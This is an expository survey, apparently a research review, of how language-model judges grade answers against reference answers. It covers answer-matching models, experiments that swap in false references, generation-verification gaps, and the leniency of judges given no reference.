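Bulian and colleagues suggest that BEM does well because its task is much easier than answering questions. Under some assumptions, answering can in theory be as hard as the hardest problems in NP, whereas checking a candidate against an answer already known to be true is "significantly simpler". This is a conjecture, but their results support it. A version of BEM that saw neither the passage nor the question still graded 89% of answers correctly. It could not have answered the questions itself with so little information, but it had the reference answers to compare against.

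Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They had language models grade answers to mathematics problems and measured agreement with a reliable rule-based checker on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without a reference and 0.98 with one. Qwen3, with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.97 with a reference, so on this task it graded far more accurately than a model about 400 times its size did without one.

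The advantage depends on the question, though. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a cycle. Finding a cycle in the candidate is easy. Working out whether the candidate is the same graph as the reference, drawn and labelled differently, can be much harder. It is also unnecessary, because a different graph with a cycle would also be correct.

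### AVA and PEDANTS

BEM compares short phrases, but many systems answer with a whole sentence from the web. In *AVA*, Vu and Moschitti (2020) trained a matcher for such answers at Amazon, mainly to estimate a system's overall accuracy. They started from 245 questions for which people had already marked many sentences as right or wrong. They paired right sentences with other right ones as positive examples and with wrong ones as negative examples, which produced 533,659 training examples with no further labelling.

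The two sentences in a positive pair in this data can have different meanings. For example, one question asks what causes left arm pain. The reference answer lists joint injuries, compressed nerves and heart attacks, while another correct sentence gives anxiety, which tenses the muscles, as the cause. A model cannot match these two answers just by recognising paraphrases.

That may be why AVA relied so much on the question. Vu and Moschitti measured the F1 of its verdicts, which combines precision with the true acceptance rate and doesn't measure shared words. The best version scored 0.747. A simpler design scored 0.625 with only the reference and the candidate, and 0.671 with only the question and the candidate. None of these scores is high, because a checker that accepted everything would have scored 0.68, given that about 52% of the test pairs were positive.

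AVA also transferred badly. When Vu and Moschitti trained the best version on pairs made from Natural Questions, its score on the same test fell to 0.419. Only about 6% of those training pairs were positive, so the model probably learned to reject answers too readily.

Unreliable individual verdicts can still give a fair average, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel. In the version of *AVA* published a year later, Vu and Moschitti (2021) estimated the accuracy of eight systems with a typical error of 3.5 points. But AVA overrated one system by 5.2 points and underrated another by 4.4, and the system it ranked first came fourth in the human ranking. AVA and the human ranking had the same four systems at the top, which fits Vu and Moschitti's conclusion that AVA is good enough to pick out the best three or four.

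PEDANTS, from Li and colleagues, grades answers with a simple statistical classifier. The classifier combines word overlap with predictions of the question's type (who, when, why and so on) and of which of seven quiz rules applies. It takes up 5 megabytes and graded 10,000 answers in a minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 needed 140 minutes and about $120 for the same number. Li and colleagues trained it on BEM's 9,090 examples and about 4,000 more that GPT-4 generated.

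Matchers that use little compute make different mistakes from those that use more. PEDANTS struggles with words outside its training vocabulary, such as "chilly" for "cold", and often fails to match "02/2018" with "Feb, 2018". A neural matcher that Li and colleagues trained on BEM's data handles synonyms better but tends to accept "queen" for "king" or "right" for "left", because it represents words with related meanings in similar ways. GPT-4 agreed with people most consistently, but it sometimes accepted "2018" when the question required "March 25, 2018".

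### Current language models as matchers

Most researchers now prompt a general language model instead of using BEM, but the instructions for judging answers have hardly changed. *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, has five models vote on each answer. The prompt tells them to accept equivalent answers and to reject any that contradict the reference, omit required information or introduce a substantive error.

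Language-model judges agree with human graders much more closely than word overlap does. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports that token F1, which measures word overlap, had a correlation of at most 0.451 with human verdicts, while the lowest for any language-model judge was 0.653.

Chandak and colleagues turned two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, into open questions and had people grade the answers of four leading models. When given the reference answer, the larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Older models were much worse, so the approach has only recently become dependable. Size also made little difference in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), where a 4-billion-parameter judge differed from a 235-billion-parameter one by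 1.4% on average, mostly because the smaller judge rejected rewordings that were less obvious.

Recent validations report agreement of roughly 88–93%. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, the judge Qwen3-32B was right on 92.7% of 300 answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests models on little-known facts, GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human annotators on 90.1% to 93.4% of answers, depending on the system. These figures look no better than BEM's, but the tests differed in difficulty. BEM's task was easier in that it compared only short phrases, and harder in that its test left out answers with identical wording.

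Judges with similar agreement rates can have opposite biases. GPT-5.6-Sol was slightly lenient. It raised the share of answers counted as complete for all four systems, by 1.4 points on average, and left their ranking unchanged. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions with official answers, was strict. It agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, and nearly all the disagreements were wrong rejections, often of answers that were correct but not specific enough. The published figures imply a true acceptance rate of 85%, a false acceptance rate of 3% and a precision of 98.6%. An answer the judge accepted was therefore almost certainly a match, but its verdicts would have put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% according to the human raters.

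Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reused BEM's design with a newer and larger training set. Their model has 210 million parameters and learned from about a million examples that a large language model had labelled. Its verdicts matched those labels on 97.7% of multiple-choice answers, 93.9% of mathematics answers and 89.2% of answers about a passage. On tasks left out of training, its accuracy ranged from 88% to nearly 99%. Leaving a family of generators out of the training data usually lowered accuracy by less than two points.

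The small model matched or beat general judges up to 70 times its size, but it had the advantage of training on labels from the same large model that labelled the test data. It could therefore learn that model's labelling conventions, while the general judges could not. People agreed with the labels 97.5% of the time, so the conventions were at least reasonable. Removing the question from the small model's input made almost no difference except on answers about a passage, where accuracy fell by five points.

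### What the reference does not cover

Human agreement in these studies shows that the judges compare answers with the reference as people do. Chandak and colleagues' graders could search the web, but the questions were so specialised that the graders could only compare each answer with the reference. *AMA-Bench* also gave its annotators the reference. If a reference is wrong, the judge and the human grader are likely to make the same mistake, which will not lower the agreement figure.

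Even a correct reference may cover only part of a candidate answer. Bulian and colleagues' definition rewards relevant additions, which was fairly safe on SQuAD because the systems copied their answers from the passage. A system that writes its own answers can invent a middle name or a more exact date. In a small experiment, BEM generally accepted answers with such invented details. *SciEGQA*'s instruction to reject substantive errors has the same problem, because the reference cannot show whether an added detail is wrong, and finding out requires fact checking.

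An answer can also be correct when the reference's author did not think of it. Li and colleagues collected disputed rulings from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* One clue asked for the capital about which the anarchist Peter Kropotkin wrote a 19th-century encyclopedia entry. The reference was Moscow, and a contestant said Saint Petersburg. The show eventually accepted this because Saint Petersburg was the Russian capital at the time. Even a perfect matcher would reject it, because Saint Petersburg is not a rewording of Moscow. Another clue asked for the third-largest planet of the solar system, with Neptune as the reference. The show also accepted Uranus, which has less mass but a larger diameter. Li and colleagues analysed 45 cases in which all seven of their methods, including GPT-4, disagreed with the experts, and found that most required fact-checking or common-sense reasoning.

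Test designers can avoid such cases by choosing their questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions specific enough to have a single correct answer, which removed more than half of the original set, and they say their results do not apply to the rest. But users choose their own questions, and many have several good answers or none that anyone has written down. A matcher only checks whether an answer means the same as a reference, so even a well-trained one can't verify an answer when no reference exists.

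## An experiment that swaps the reference answer

A judge that only checks whether answers match a reference will accept a wrong answer when the reference is wrong in the same way. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether language-model judges would do this. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and had thirteen judges grade short answers against them. The task takes no expertise, because each answer plainly agrees with the reference or contradicts it. Most of the judges still matched answers to the false references far less accurately than to the original ones, apparently because the false ones conflicted with their stored knowledge.

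### One question, four pairings

One question is about who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference answer is the tiger Shere Khan, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell, an American actor. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote two candidate answers, one to match each reference. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four grading tasks.

| Reference | Candidate names | Label that follows from the reference | Verdict from the facts alone |
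|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | correct |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | incorrect |

Lee and colleagues count a verdict as right if it agrees with the reference, even when the reference is false. In the first two rows the reference and the facts lead to the same verdict, so a judge can use either. In the last two they lead to opposite verdicts. If A₁ to A₄ are a judge's accuracy on the four pairings, in the order of the table, the accuracy gap is:

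gap = (A₁ + A₂)/2 − (A₃ + A₄)/2

A judge that only compared the two answers would have a gap of 0. One that ignored the reference and always had the facts right would score 100% in the first two rows and 0% in the last two, a gap of 100 points.

On the fourth pairing of the Mowgli question, GPT-4o's verdict depended on the prompt. With the standard prompt, it accepted Bing Russell, as it should have given the reference. When prompted to reason first, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. It then rejected the candidate, which counts as an error.

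The researchers repeated this with up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, using two main kinds of swap. A random swap replaces the reference answer with an unrelated one, such as 126 instead of 10 for the number of University of California campuses. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. The researchers kept a plausible swap only if all thirteen judges answered no when asked directly whether it was correct.

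### Similar scores, different behaviour

The largest drops came with random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Qwen-3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. A version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason at length before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 hardly changed, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

The separate results for the last two pairings rule out guessing as the explanation for a score near 50%. The next table shows what six of the judges accepted when they had a swapped reference.

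| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Accuracy | Accepted the true answer (should be 0%) | Accepted the swapped answer (should be 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3% | 16% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.1% | 77% | 47% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 58.3% | 76% | 93% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 85.2% | 25% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 8% | 99% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly everything, including true answers that did not match the reference and false answers that did. In effect, it required an answer to be true and also match the reference. The small thinking model accepted most answers that met either condition. Qwen-2.5-72B relied more on its own knowledge, accepting true answers more often than answers that matched the reference. Only GPT-5 consistently followed the reference.

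Lee and colleagues explain the drop by saying that judges rely too much on stored knowledge and disregard the reference. That explanation fits Qwen-2.5-72B fairly well but fits GPT-4o less well. GPT-4o accepted nearly all the true answers when the reference agreed with them and only 15% when it did not, so the reference still had a large effect on its verdicts. However, matching the reference was no longer enough for an answer to be accepted.

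### Evidence that stored knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues tested whether swapping the reference confuses a judge regardless of what it knows. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For a question about the word for the separation of church and state, the original reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". With these swaps the gap nearly vanished, so changing the reference does no harm by itself.

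The control is less decisive than it looks, though, because on these questions the original reference conflicts with the judge's answer. If judges always followed stored knowledge over the reference, they should do much worse with the original reference, and the gap should be strongly negative. A gap near zero suggests that stored knowledge has less influence on such questions, perhaps because the model is unsure or because both answers seem acceptable.

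For questions about people, the researchers swapped in either a famous name or an obscure one. Gaps were larger with famous names, as one would expect if the judge's stored knowledge is the cause. When Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the actor who played the Elephant Man, a judge had plenty of knowledge that contradicted the reference. It had much less when the unfamiliar name Jeong Ji-u replaced Karpal Singh as the father of Ramkarpal Singh. Gaps were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

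The size of the gap depends on how far-fetched the reference is, as well as on whether there is a conflict. For GPT-4o on SciQ, the gap was 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 with plausible ones, even though GPT-4o had denied the plausible swaps too. A human grader whose answer key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy might also suspect a clerical error and stop following the key. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their swaps can look implausible, but argue that a judge should apply the reference regardless.

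### Prompts that did not help

The standard prompt was the one OpenAI published with its SimpleQA benchmark, which many researchers use. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to it with GPT-4o. The table gives the resulting gaps on SciQ, in points.

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Given examples of swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
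| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning first, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction helped most with random swaps, but about two thirds of the gap remained. Reasoning improved results with plausible swaps but worsened them with random ones. A gap of 66.2 points means accuracy with swapped references was at most 33.8%, whereas a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o must therefore often have accepted the true answer even though it contradicted the reference. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference by appealing to facts about the world.

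### Whether larger models do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists across model sizes, and their figures support this when size is considered alone. Accuracy on SciQ with random swaps fell from 57.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 to 45.7% for the 32-billion version and 35.1% for the 72-billion version. The larger models probably knew more of the answers, so a false reference conflicted with what they knew more often. In the Llama 3.1 family, accuracy rose with size, but only from 44.2% to 56.5%.

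GPT-5 is a clear exception, with a drop of less than three points on each of the four datasets. The larger thinking model is a partial exception. Training a model to reason may help, but it was not enough for the small thinking model, and asking GPT-4o to reason made its results worse. With so few models, and with GPT-5's size unpublished, the study can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of size. It shows that a larger model is not necessarily a more faithful grader, but it doesn't rule out that some models will be faithful.

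Newer judges seem, if anything, to follow false references too readily. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. In one condition, the judges received a false solution. One of the five, DeepSeek-V3.2, had created these solutions by introducing errors such as a flipped sign or a result changed by a factor of ten. The average marking error, as a share of the available marks, was 0.07–0.11 with the correct solution, 0.09–0.19 with none and 0.22–0.38 with the false one. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the false solution led the judges to withhold between about 29% and 60% of the marks on average. Five entirely correct answers received a zero from all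 five judges.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yeadon and colleagues asked for strict marking against the solution and for a mark without reasoning, and many of their questions required a calculation instead of a well-known fact. They also wrote no answers to match the false solutions, so they tested only the third of the four pairings. GPT-4o rejected most true answers on that pairing as well. Without the fourth pairing, a judge that follows the reference looks much the same as one that requires an answer to be both true and a match.

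When a judge rejects a true answer because the reference is false, Lee and colleagues count the verdict as right, but Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error. GPT-5 was the most faithful of the six judges in the table above, while its successor, GPT-5.2, had one of the highest errors with false solutions, at 0.38.

### When overriding the reference is a fault

If a judge's task is to apply an answer key, ignoring the key is a fault. The *VerifyBench* prompt defines the task this way by forbidding the judge to verify answers itself. Following the key is useful because the reference may be newer than the judge's training data, as with a revised timetable, or may record a convention the judge can't know. A judge that overrides references mainly on famous subjects also applies different standards to different questions, and a reader of the final score can't see where it did so.

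A judge's own answer may also be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a method in which a judge first answers the question, then uses that answer to guide its grading. Judges became better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but graded less accurately when it was wrong, because they penalised answers that might have been correct.

Whether overriding pays depends on which source makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that the reference is wrong on a share k of questions and the judge's own answer is wrong on a share b, and that the mistakes are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the judge's answer is:

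k(1 − b) / (k(1 − b) + b(1 − k))

The judge is right in more than half of these conflicts only if k, the share of references that are wrong, is greater than b, the share of the judge's own answers that are wrong. With 5% of references wrong and 10% of the judge's answers wrong, the judge would be right in only 32% of them. GPT-4o's own answers differed from the original reference on 96 of 1,000 SciQ questions. GPT-4o would do better to follow those references, at least as a general policy, unless roughly a tenth of them are wrong.

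### When the answer key is wrong

On difficult benchmarks, the reference answer can be wrong and the model's answer right. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They converted the answers to numbers to compare them directly with the experts' solutions, because a language-model judge would have added another source of error. At first they marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. Checking with the experts revealed subtle errors in the original solutions, and after the experts corrected these, every disputed answer proved right. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

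All but one of the disagreements the researchers initially counted as Astra's errors were therefore errors in the key. In the formula, b was 2% and k was higher, so Astra's answers were a better guide to these problems than the original solutions. Where the key was wrong, a perfect matcher would have marked correct answers wrong, and so would a judge as faithful to the key as GPT-5. But relying on the judge's own answers would be a bad policy with a weaker model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems, so it would often have overruled a correct key.

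Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and widened the key to accept the conventions the systems had chosen. Such gaps are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. They traced 194 of 308 faults to a flawed question or reference, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. On four of the benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, so these figures don't give the error rate of an average key. On the other two, they reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers and still found flaws in 30 of 50 and 21 of 56.

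Some of these flaws were in the question rather than the answer. One question asked for an energy without saying which of two standard conventions to use, and the results differ by a factor of four. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which corrects flawed items in the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, reports that eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average, and 30 to 40 points on the items with a faulty problem or answer.

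These findings strongly support questioning reference answers, but they give weaker support for overriding them as Lee and colleagues' judges did. Those judges overrode references most often on stable, well-known facts, but reference errors are probably more common on research problems, where a judge has nothing to recall and would have to solve the problem again. Even on trivia, judges accept few of the correct answers that a reference list omits. Feng and colleagues found 26 such answers while developing their grader. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

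A judge that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" has to settle any conflict between the reference and the facts without reporting it. Feng and colleagues built a grader that records each of its checks in a separate field, so a person can look up the cases where the two disagree. Chandra and colleagues looked for such cases by hand when they took Astra's rejected answers back to the experts. Reviewing only rejected answers misses cases where the reference solution is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, because that answer is accepted.

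### Which source a verdict rests on

Ordinary validation reveals little about whether a judge follows the reference or its own knowledge. Most references are right, so a judge that habitually overrides them can still score very well, because overriding seldom changes the verdict. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, although the Gemini grader occasionally drew on outside knowledge. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was correct under another, more obvious reading of an ambiguous question about *The Cat in the Hat*.

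Swapping the reference shows whether a judge relies on it, because the question and the candidate answer stay the same. If the verdict changes, the reference influenced it. If the judge still accepts the true answer when the reference is false, its verdict depends on something other than the reference. The experiment needs to pair the swapped reference with both the true answer and an answer that matches the reference, because a judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything both average 50% across the two pairings.

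Following a false reference doesn't show that a judge lacks the relevant knowledge. GPT-5 denied every plausible swap when asked directly, yet graded almost perfectly in line with them. Overriding a false reference also doesn't show that a judge has checked the fact. SciQ and Natural Questions have been public for years, so when GPT-4o rejects Bing Russell, it may only be matching the candidate against a label it saw in training, and swapping the reference can't rule that out.

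## Judging from memory, without a reference answer

In the reference-swapping experiment, judges often overrode the reference answer they were given with stored knowledge. A checker with neither a reference nor a source text has only its stored knowledge and whatever it can work out. Some research finds that language models check answers better than they produce them, which suggests that a model could check answers to questions it can't answer. However, other research finds that judges grade badly on questions they can't answer themselves.

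### Three kinds of generation-verification gap

Researchers call the first finding the generation-verification gap. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three forms of it, which have different causes.

A model may recognize a fact that it fails to recall, much as a person may pick a name from a list but be unable to recall it unprompted. For example, it may answer "London" when asked for the capital of France, yet say yes when asked whether the capital is Paris. This is probably partly because verifying means choosing between two words, while answering means producing a whole sequence from the full vocabulary, where one wrong word can spoil the answer.

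The computational gap arises when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but checking 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. The aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise good work without being able to produce it, as when a reader admires Shakespeare. Nobody can measure an aesthetic verdict objectively, whereas a verdict on a fact is right or wrong.

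### Allowing for guesses

Someone who knows nothing about France will almost never come up with "Paris", but can get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right by tossing a coin. A fair comparison has to allow for this. If α is the share of candidates that are wrong, and t and f are the true and false acceptance rates, Davidson and colleagues' corrected score is:

score = (1 − α)t + α(1 − f) − max(α, 1 − α)

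When half the candidates are wrong, the score simplifies to (t − f)/2, which is 0 for a checker that guesses at random and 0.5 for a perfect one.

The correction doesn't help if the wrong candidates are as easy to reject as "Banana" for the capital of France. A checker that knows which words name capital cities, but not which country each belongs to, can reject "Banana" but can't tell whether "Paris" or "London" is right. It gets a perfect 0.5 if every wrong answer is "Banana" and 0 if every wrong answer is "London".

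### Teaching models 150 invented facts

Nobody outside the large AI companies knows how often a given fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues used invented facts. They had a language model generate 25 facts in each of six categories, such as medicine and politics, and ten differently worded sentences for each fact. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on the sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training data didn't include the test questions, which asked either for an answer, such as the cure, or whether a given answer was right.

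All four families learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, a model could confirm facts that it almost never produced when asked. This gap shrank with further training, although it never closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers use to track a model's progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

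In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to a fact in all its training sentences and continued training. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. None of the training sentences included a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news rarely includes one either. A checker that knows a railway timetable only from memory might likewise accept both a train's old arrival time and its new one.

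A model that accepts two incompatible answers seems to be matching paraphrases of statements it has seen before, rather than checking them against a single stored fact. The wrong candidates in the study paired an invented cure with a real disease, as in the claim that Hoibalbali cures malaria, so a model could pass by recognising which names had appeared together. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases because it is unclear whether one imaginary drug cures another imaginary disease. The old answer after an update was a harder test because it had appeared with the right disease, and the models accepted it.

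### GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. These were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. They kept the false versions close to the truth, for example by changing a score by at most ten points or altering two of the five lottery numbers.

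The pattern was the same as for the invented facts. Models could neither state nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify better-covered facts but not reliably state them, and they could do both for the best-covered facts. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

The table gives averages over the three sets of facts, in percent. The last column is a benchmark calculated from the first. It is the accuracy a model would have if it verified by recalling the answer when it could and guessing at random when it couldn't. For a model that can state a share g of the answers, this accuracy is g + (1 − g)/2.

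| Model | Stated the right answer | Accepted true statements | Accepted false statements | Verification accuracy | Recall plus coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 36 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 71 | 46 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 49 | 71 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 17 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 25 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 44 | 67 | 68 |

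Verification accuracy is 18 to 39 points higher than the share of answers stated correctly, but for every model except Nano it is within two points of the benchmark. On average, then, these models verify about as well as they would if they could check only the facts they can state and guessed the rest.

The averages include cases where verification accuracy is clearly above the benchmark. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score half the time, which sets the benchmark at 75%. Its verification accuracy was 84%, since it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine two friends, Alice and Bob, who disagree about such a score when Alice is right. If the model checks each claim separately, it will support only Alice 70% of the time and only Bob 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it will accept both claims or neither.

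Since GPT 5.4 beats the benchmark on these games but not on average, it must fall short elsewhere, probably on lottery numbers. In 40% of lottery cases, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the false numbers. Even on NBA scores, they both accepted a false score 17% of the time, more than twice as often as if their errors were independent. Asking a second company's model is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems.

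More reasoning did not help much either. When the researchers raised GPT 5.4 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted 91% of true statements, up from 71%, but also 57% of false ones, up from 46%. The share of answers it could state hardly changed, presumably because reasoning can't supply a lottery number that the model never stored.

The models also gave less warning when verifying. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to state an obscure fact, but no model ever declined to verify one. The Gemini models often claimed to have checked a database first, although as far as the researchers know, the models had no access to one.

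In a further test, models judged whether a song held a certain position in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American chart of popular songs. They rejected a random top-ten song more often than one that held the same position in a nearby week, and they had the most trouble with songs from the week just before or after. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to old answers that survive an update. That fits GPT 5.4, which was more easily misled by songs from earlier weeks than from later ones. But Gemini 3 Flash made about as many mistakes with later weeks as with earlier ones, which suggests that it just confuses neighbouring dates.

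### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

The opposing evidence comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether a model can grade answers to a question it can't answer itself, without a reference answer. The researchers collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Forty questions came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a popular benchmark. The other 160 were new questions about business and finance that took about an hour each to write. Three analysts with finance degrees graded every response using a reference solution, and marked a response wrong if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the responses on which the analysts reached no verdict.

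Five of the six models then served as judges. The table shows their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, separately for questions the judge had answered correctly itself and questions it had got wrong. "Own" means the judge's own answer served as the reference.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own | Answered wrongly: human reference |
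|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. They did poorly because they lacked the answer, not because these questions were especially hard to grade. With a human reference, three of the five judges agreed with the analysts at least as well on these questions as on the others. The samples are small, with margins of error of up to about 0.14, but the drop on these questions is large for every judge except Yi.

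An overall score can hide this weakness. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so most of the verdicts in its average are on questions it could answer. The average would be even higher on an easier test.

A good reference made up for a weaker judge. With human references, the small Qwen model scored 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't, while GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, scored 0.52 and 0.13. The comparison is rough because the two judges could answer different questions. On the easier task of picking the correct response from a pair, GPT-4o with its own references did better on questions it could answer, scoring 0.86 against 0.78 for Qwen with human references.

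The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. Unchecked answers are risky. GPT-4 wrote the 40 MT-Bench references, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One dropped a minus sign and gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none because it led judges to reject correct responses, though they occasionally overruled the reference.

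### Leniency without a reference

Judges without a reference also tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found this in tests across three languages, reported in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, though this is the maximum over all their settings and the typical effect was smaller. On a sample that people had also graded, the changes generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

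Ratings of overall quality show a similar tendency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale. The suggested reason is that most responses seem strong in isolation. Judges given a reference may instead wrongly reject answers more often than they wrongly accept them. In Feng and colleagues' trivia data, judging by references produced 66 wrong rejections and 5 wrong acceptances among 624 answers.

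Leniency isn't universal, though. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, compared a leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, with two small Qwen3 models as judges. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is, and computed the true answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on the same small model, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The precision figures below are calculated from the published error rates.

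| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no reference | Correct answers rejected, no reference | Precision, no reference | Precision, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 62% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.7% | 41.1% | 25% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 22.4% | 26% | 58% |

Without a reference answer, Opus was strict, rejecting nearly a third of the correct answers. The Qwen models were lenient, and an answer they accepted was only about five percentage points more likely to be correct than one picked at random. Both gave the top rank to the worst system, which answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers.

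In the Gemini family, too, smaller models were more lenient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was as good at rejecting false statements as at accepting true ones. But GPT 5.4 was lenient even at full size, so a developer can't assume that a large model will be strict.

Without a reference, Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the one system, of six, that queried the database directly, compared with 6–11% for the systems that searched text. It therefore estimated that system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. A precise figure from a database query probably looks right even when the query is wrong. When the researchers showed Opus the queries and their results, it caught some of the mistakes, such as a mean in place of a median, but still accepted 26% of the wrong answers. With the reference, it accepted 0.8%.

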